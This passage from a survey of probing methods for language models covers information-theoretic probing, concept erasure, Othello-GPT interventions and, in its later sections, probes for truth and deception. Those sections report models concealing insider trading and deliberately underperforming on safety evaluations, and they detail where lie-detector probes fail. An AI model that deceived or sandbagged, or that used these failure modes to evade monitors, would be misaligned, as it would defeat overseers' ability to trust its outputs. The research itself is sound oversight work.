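H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. In the English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without the representation. The best probe using BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits.

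According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase the information that its input contains about something else. BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, provided that different sentences always produce different vectors, because someone could then in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. For a sentence S, therefore,

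I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

The same equation holds for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. All models that keep sentences distinct therefore encode the same amount of information about parts of speech, and we would learn about English from a perfect probe, not about BERT. Models can still differ in how easy that information is to extract, just as an encrypted letter contains the same message as the original but is much harder to read.

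Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the advice to prefer simple probes. They argued that a real probe gives only a lower limit on the information present, and that a more accurate probe gives a tighter limit. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. They also said that control tasks are unlike real language, because in a control task a word such as "love" always has the same label, whether it is a noun or a verb.

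Their own results show why ease of extraction matters in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, BERT reduced uncertainty about parts of speech by only 0.16 bits more than fastText did, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages, BERT's estimated advantage was zero or negative, including −0.13 bits for Turkish. The theory rules out a negative advantage because BERT's vectors also reveal which word is present, so the negative estimates arose because the probes failed to extract everything from the available data.

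Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers measure ease of extraction but did not define it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines it by measuring information relative to a learner that has limited data and may have wrong assumptions. Processing can add information for such a learner by making a pattern easier to learn.

The advice to use the most accurate probe conflicts with Barez and colleagues' recommendation to use a simple probe unless there is a good reason for a complex one. The right choice depends on the question. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether anyone could recover a property, such as sensitive information about a person, from a model's vectors, while a simple one is better for finding out whether the property is directly accessible.

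### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from vectors. In its setup, Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total has to include the bits needed to give it to him.

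The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue to the end. If n₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

description length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

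A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples produces a short code, because the labels after those examples take few bits to encode. The variational code instead adds the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters to the bits needed to encode the labels. This code is shorter when the probe has few parameters and their values don't need to be precise.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to an MLP with two hidden layers, one of the least selective probes in Hewitt and Liang's study. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-free word vectors.

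| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, control task | Code, parts of speech | Code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real parts of speech, since arbitrary labels depend only on the word, while parts of speech also depend on context that these vectors lack. But the arbitrary labels needed a much longer code, because the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code gave similar results and also removed unneeded parts of the probe during training. At layer 1, it shrank the probe's two middle layers from 1,000 numbers each to 55 and 35 for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for arbitrary labels.

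Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0, and with eight of them accuracy was higher on the control task than on real parts of speech. Description length was shorter for real parts of speech with all ten. Changing only the random starting values could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random parameters above them. On parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, and the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The trained model had the shorter code on nearly all the tasks. One exception was coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was 56,800 bits for the trained model and 54,300 for the random one, although the online code was still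 shorter for the trained model.

Description length is better than accuracy for comparing representations because it reflects both how well a probe performs and how much effort that takes. But the effort depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data. The model's later layers do different calculations from the probe, so information that is easy for an MLP to learn isn't necessarily easy for those layers to use.

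### Controls in recent studies

Some researchers still use control tasks much as Hewitt and Liang designed them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives arbitrary labels to words and calculates selectivity from accuracies averaged over several random starts.

A more common check is to shuffle the labels of all the training examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that this reduced a three-way probe's accuracy from 0.69–0.91, depending on the model, to about 0.33 in all 13 models. This check can reveal mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it can't detect memorisation. Labels shuffled example by example have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on those. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, a probe that memorises words can succeed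 on new sentences.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains a probe on short character sequences from the text instead of on the model's vectors. If this probe is as accurate as the one trained on the vectors, the wording alone is enough to predict the label that well.

The best controls target the shortcut that the probe is most likely to use in the experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They had the models write out their reasoning and saved the vector at each token. They then patched each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

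Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out a vector's position. To measure how well, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes. They trained the first to predict an arbitrary label for each position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any link to the question. The table shows how often a probe scores a vector that recovers the answer higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

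| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Arbitrary label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a small part of the probes' success. The real probe also did better than the probe with labels shuffled within positions on all 25 tasks in both models. Vectors from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe only on questions left out of its training. However, neither control assigns labels by word, so the probes may still partly rely on which word a vector belongs to.

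### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because the information is absent, but also because the probe is too simple, was trained on too few examples or was applied to the wrong layer or token. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude that a property is absent because a probe did badly.

A probe's prediction error gives a lower limit on the information in a representation, and a lower limit of zero is compatible with any amount. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses such a limit for a model that answers questions about images. It reports selectivity below 10 percentage points at one position and concludes that there was no structure specific to the answer there. That conclusion is too strong, especially from a test of only 191 questions.

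A negative result is more convincing if a stronger probe fails too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes this check in small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. In one case, a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the linear probe probably didn't fail because it was too simple. The model may still contain information that neither probe could learn to extract from the available examples.

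A model's own output layer can also fail to use information that its vectors contain. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia-1B early in its training, using the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model gave "is" a higher score than the correct "are". The same vector gave "are" the higher score when compared with the vocabulary vectors from the end of training. The vector already contained the subject's number, but the early model's output layer did not yet use it to predict the right verb.

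Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar gap on a set of yes-or-no questions about causes. Their probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.52, almost the same as guessing. Yet the vectors differed in a way that could be used to improve the model's answers. For each question, the researchers calculated a direction by subtracting half the average failed vector from the average recovering vector. Turning the model's last vector towards this direction before the model answered raised its accuracy from 56% to 86%.

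The two results are compatible because the probe used one rule for all questions, whereas each direction applied to a single question and depended on knowing which vectors had led to the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, recovering vectors may favour "yes" for one question and "no" for another, which a single linear probe could not capture.

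## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A probe can succeed on information that is of no use to the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on tasks in which a property never varied, so it could not help a model choose the right answer. For one version, they took a natural language inference dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. In another version all the subjects were singular, and in a third all the objects were singular.

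They trained recurrent networks and simpler models that add up word vectors, then probed the resulting sentence vectors for tense and number. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the ordinary data. The words that showed the tense or number in the probe's test sentences never did so in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would give 50%.

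| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead and used the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But with random vectors, too, accuracy was about the same whether the tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

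The sorting by tense was automatic and imperfect, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An experiment with artificial text avoids this problem. The models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random later position. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less well in models with smaller vectors. None of these models were transformers, but the results show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it.

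### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by erasing a property from BERT's vectors and checking how well BERT still predicts words. They first train a linear probe, whose weights define a direction w, and then remove the part of each vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and w · w is 1, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6). This step, called a projection, makes the product of w and every vector zero, so the probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. A probe with several labels has a direction for each, and the projection removes them all.

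A new probe may still find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Hao and Linzen collected their directions for grammatical number in much the same way.

Removing any part of a vector might damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They worked on the final layer of BERT-base, where vectors have 768 dimensions. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its predictions were right 94% of the time before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

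| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
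| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries much better than chance, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction (about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the comparison is uneven because the number of directions removed varies so much between properties. The phrase boundary result is clearer evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode.

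The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of any vector. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing these directions and removing random ones both reduced its accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. There is stronger evidence that BERT uses the 12 parts of speech, because removing them reduced accuracy to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point in this test, so BERT may use them somewhat when it can't see the word.

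Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", mistakes we would expect from a model without information about which kind of word should come next.

Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers. Probes could decode parts of speech in every layer, but with the words visible, removing this information from layer 11 lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 points more than random removal did. Tenney and colleagues had placed the information in the early layers, so a property may not matter most for the output in the layers where it is easiest to decode. When Elazar and colleagues removed it from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6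 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can apparently reconstruct much of the property from what is left.

### When a probe uses the wrong features

Amnesic probing assumes that the directions a probe finds belong to the property it predicts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions. They consider vectors in which some numbers represent the property and the others represent something else. Even if the property's own numbers are enough to label every training example correctly, the probe may give weight to the other numbers when these are correlated with the property in the examples closest to the boundary between the labels. The proof applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance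 from the boundary to the closest examples.

Their illustration has two features, profession and gender. Suppose the first number in a vector is positive for surgeons and negative for teachers, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The training data contain four kinds of vector:

| Person | Original vector | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
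| Man, teacher | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, teacher | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could identify everyone's gender from the second number alone, but the first two vectors would then be only 1 from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers is also always right, and all four vectors are about 1.41 from its boundary. The probe with the widest margin therefore uses the direction (1, 1), which mixes gender with profession.

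A classifier that identifies professions from the first number and ignores gender is always right before the projection, but afterwards it has to guess for the first two people. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. The projection also leaves some information about gender, because the first number now depends on both features. A woman surgeon with the vector (1, 3) would end up at (−1, 1) and be misclassified as a teacher, although the classifier would still be right about the man with the vector (1, −3). A second projection would remove the remaining information about both gender and profession, because it would reduce every vector to (0, 0).

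Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. They trained classifiers on examples in which a concept always had the same value, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "nobody". Whenever the concept was correlated with the correct answer in the data used for INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance.

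Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an experiment with artificial text, the concept and the correct answer agreed in 80% of examples. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal began.

Removing random directions is not an adequate control, because it doesn't target the correlated features that INLP removes by mistake. Elazar and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. This restored BERT's accuracy for most properties, but they acknowledge that the labels could be making up for the loss of other information. The drop in accuracy after removing part-of-speech information may therefore be partly due to the loss of correlated features, although the confusion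 between kinds of words suggests that BERT uses parts of speech too.

### Board positions in a model of Othello

The results of probing and intervention agree much better in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the current colours of the discs, which have to be worked out from the list of past moves.

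In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the move lists of 20 million random Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

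An MLP probe read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's vectors with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer. In an untrained network, the error rate never fell below 25%. To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the vector x in small steps:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error for the altered board)

Each step makes the probe more likely to predict the opposite colour on that square. Changing one layer was unlikely to be enough, since later layers also use unchanged information from earlier ones. The intervention therefore changed the last token's vector in every layer from the fourth onwards.

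They compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted each missing or illegal move as an error. Without the intervention, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position because its predictions still fitted the old board. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12. For boards that can never occur in a real game, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

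This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal when a disc changes colour, and general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that set of moves. It is also hard to argue that the model had only learned which moves tend to follow which games, because no game in its training data led to the impossible boards.

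Later experiments made it less likely that a flexible probe had worked out the board itself. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", which swap with each turn. Their linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares in the best layer. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, even though the information was in the model.

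The new probe also made the intervention simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector at each layer, which left only 0.10 errors per position. They could also empty an occupied square, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Interventions based on two different probes therefore changed the model's moves in line with the rules.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than a complete and correct board. Changing the representation still changed the model's moves as intended in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

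In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples. This adds to the evidence that such models represent the board, but such a match can't show that the models use that representation.

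### Scoring the interventions

Language rarely has rules as exact as those of Othello, so researchers need other ways to check whether an intervention changed what it was supposed to change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two scores. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks, is a different measure.) The two scores combine into a third:

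reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low too.

Canby and colleagues tested six intervention methods on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and selectivity was measured on the number of the other noun, "keys". Separate validation probes were trained to predict both numbers from the altered vectors. If an intervention is meant to make the subject plural and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim is to erase the number, the probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. The table shows the results for BERT's final layer.

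| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse the number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse the number, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverse the number, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

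AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, but AlterRep moves each vector to the other side of the boundary instead of projecting it onto the boundary. With most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. But no method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, and the nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing scored badly because it has no equivalent in real sentences. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes the subject plural, but no English noun in this position would leave the subject without grammatical number. The validation probes had not been trained on vectors that lacked this information, so their predictions for such vectors may be unreliable. Low completeness could therefore mean either that some information about number remained or that the validation probe failed. The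 selectivity scores are also limited because they cover only one other property. An intervention could leave the grammatical number of "keys" intact and still damage BERT's information about the meaning of the sentence.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to newer models and added HDMI, a method that chooses the direction without a probe. To replace "is" with "are", HDMI changes the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". In the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' vocabulary vectors. The table shows reliability on sentences from the same collection.

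| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |

HDMI did best in both models on these sentences, but it did worse than other methods on some other constructions. On one of those, HDMI scored 0.63 in Llama, while FGSM scored 0.96.

A high score for HDMI shows that it is useful for controlling a model's output, but is weak evidence about what information the model normally uses. HDMI pushes the final vector towards "are", so the model will favour "are" whether or not it usually chooses verbs by the number of the subject. A probe-based method chooses its direction without using the verb, so the verb might not change. If it does, that is some evidence that the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

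### Effects of unfamiliar vectors

An effect on the output shows that the model is sensitive to the change, but the change may have made the vector unlike any that the model normally produces. In work on a method for editing text, Khorasani and colleagues report that replacing one word's vector with a weighted average of several word vectors quickly made the model's text less fluent, even with no other change. A drop in accuracy after an intervention could also result from an unusual vector and have nothing to do with the property under study.

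Controls can make general damage a less likely explanation for an intervention's effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its interventions with no change, random changes and changes aimed at the wrong target. Its models simulate how an environment develops, but the same comparisons would be useful for language models. A change aimed at the wrong target is a stricter control than a random one because it can be just as large and come from the same method. If changing the model's representation of the subject from singular to plural changes the verb it predicts, but doing the same to another noun does not, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

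Even a specific effect may not occur when the model runs normally, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found with the plural feature they set by hand in Pythia-70m. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying the new value from the model's run on another real sentence, as in activation patching. The model does produce this value, though perhaps never together with the rest of the current sentence.

A model may use a property even if intervening on it has no effect. BERT's later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed, and Nanda and colleagues had to intervene on several layers of Othello-GPT to change its moves. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a property, researchers should check that later layers have not restored it and that the model can't get the same information from other tokens.

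## Does a probe measure the same property on new kinds of text?

Researchers usually test a probe on new sentences of the same kind as its training sentences. In other kinds of text, the property may occur with different words, topics or instructions, and a probe that relied on those in its training sentences will fail. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in probes for truth and deception, partly because a reliable probe could show when a model writes something that contradicts its own information.

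A truth probe should respond to whether a statement is correct, and a deception probe to whether the model is trying to mislead. A model that has learned a wrong date will state it without deceiving anyone, and a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Researchers train both kinds of probe on contrasting sets of examples, and what a probe learns depends on all the differences between the sets.

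### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They took the model's vector at the end of each statement and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction θ, much as Li and Kim later did for grammaticality. Marks and Tegmark preferred this method to logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, because logistic regression can tilt its direction to reduce interference from other features.

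The probes worked on topics that were not in their training data. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

A probe could separate true statements from false ones by tracking how probable they are, since true statements are often more probable. Negation can reverse this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the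 truth probes must respond to more than probability.

A direction found on one dataset did not always separate true from false statements in another. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than", but in the largest model the two directions were aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association between terms, such as "Beijing" and "China", which would go with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Training probes on statements together with their opposites generally improved accuracy on other datasets.

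They also added θ to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it from those of true ones, to see whether the model would change its verdict. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. Logistic regression gave a direction that classified the statements about equally well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth in general. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in these Spanish statements, so a strong effect on them can't show which of the two a direction represents.

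*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way training could produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model can predict later text better by separating true statements from false ones. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to make this distinction.

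Marks and Tegmark explicitly left deception and compliance out of their definition of truth. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false, but the model has done what the user asked.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers (2025) trained a linear probe to detect an intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the same statement in both cases. The probe learns to predict from the statement's vectors which instruction the model received. The researchers left out each statement's last five tokens, so the probe might get the vectors for "The blue whale is the" but not for the "largest" or "smallest" that came next. The labels therefore record which instruction the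 model received, not whether it lied.

The usual score for such probes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means that the probe tends to score honest answers above deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers reported more than 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They also reported that the probe caught 96% of a set of role-played lies, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

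Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the instructions told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set of known facts that the model was under pressure to misstate. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The vectors therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within almost every dataset, but the direction learned from the original instructions often failed to separate them.

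The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the known facts from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the probes detect intent, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. The result shows that the instructions determine what a probe detects, but the instructions differ in more than the intent they describe, so the probes may be detecting something other than intent.

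Natarajan and colleagues also suggest that the original probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive.

### Eight probes and role-played falsehoods

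Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, September 2026). They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

At first, the false answers followed a character's instructions and the true ones followed an assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instructions. Three further tests reversed the usual link between truth and something that often accompanies it:

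- In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- In the belief test, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but had no instruction to say so.
- In the compliance test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave "[11]" or "(13)".

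The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes four of the eight probes, a version of the Marks and Tegmark approach adapted to conversations, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in conversations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
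| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and lies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed reliable until the compliance test, in which both answers followed the same instructions. All but one scored below 0.4 on it, which suggests that those probes had partly learned whether the model was following its instructions. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round in the belief test (0.000) and the first test (0.196).

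The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to give a wrong answer, and both the right and the wrong answer were labelled by correctness, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is better evidence that separating truth from compliance helped. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

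### When is a false statement a false alarm?

In their paper *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on text that was false or described a lie but was not meant to deceive. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic remarks, the answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and the lines an actor was rehearsing. One of the actor's lines was a student's invented excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week".

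The false alarm rate stayed below 36% when the task was to translate or paraphrase a deceptive line. The translations still contained deceptive content, so the probes weren't responding to that content alone. The context in which the model produced the line seems to have mattered too.

The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of a medieval peasant's statements, and the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues count the 96% as false alarms because the peasant sincerely believes the statements. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, a false statement by a medieval physician is a lie that a probe should flag, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Both definitions are defensible, but no probe can satisfy both on the same text, so a score for "deception" is hard to interpret until the researchers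 say how they label such cases.

### Truth and the expected answer

A probe trained to detect truth can also track the expected answer instead, if the two coincide throughout its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The table compares a probe that tracks the truth with one that tracks the answer the game calls for.

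| Who asks | Secret value | Expected answer | Score if the probe tracks truth | Score if the probe tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

If the training data contain only conversations with allies, the labels for truth and for the expected answer are identical. More conversations of this kind, or higher accuracy on them, can't show which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so for any probe

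AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

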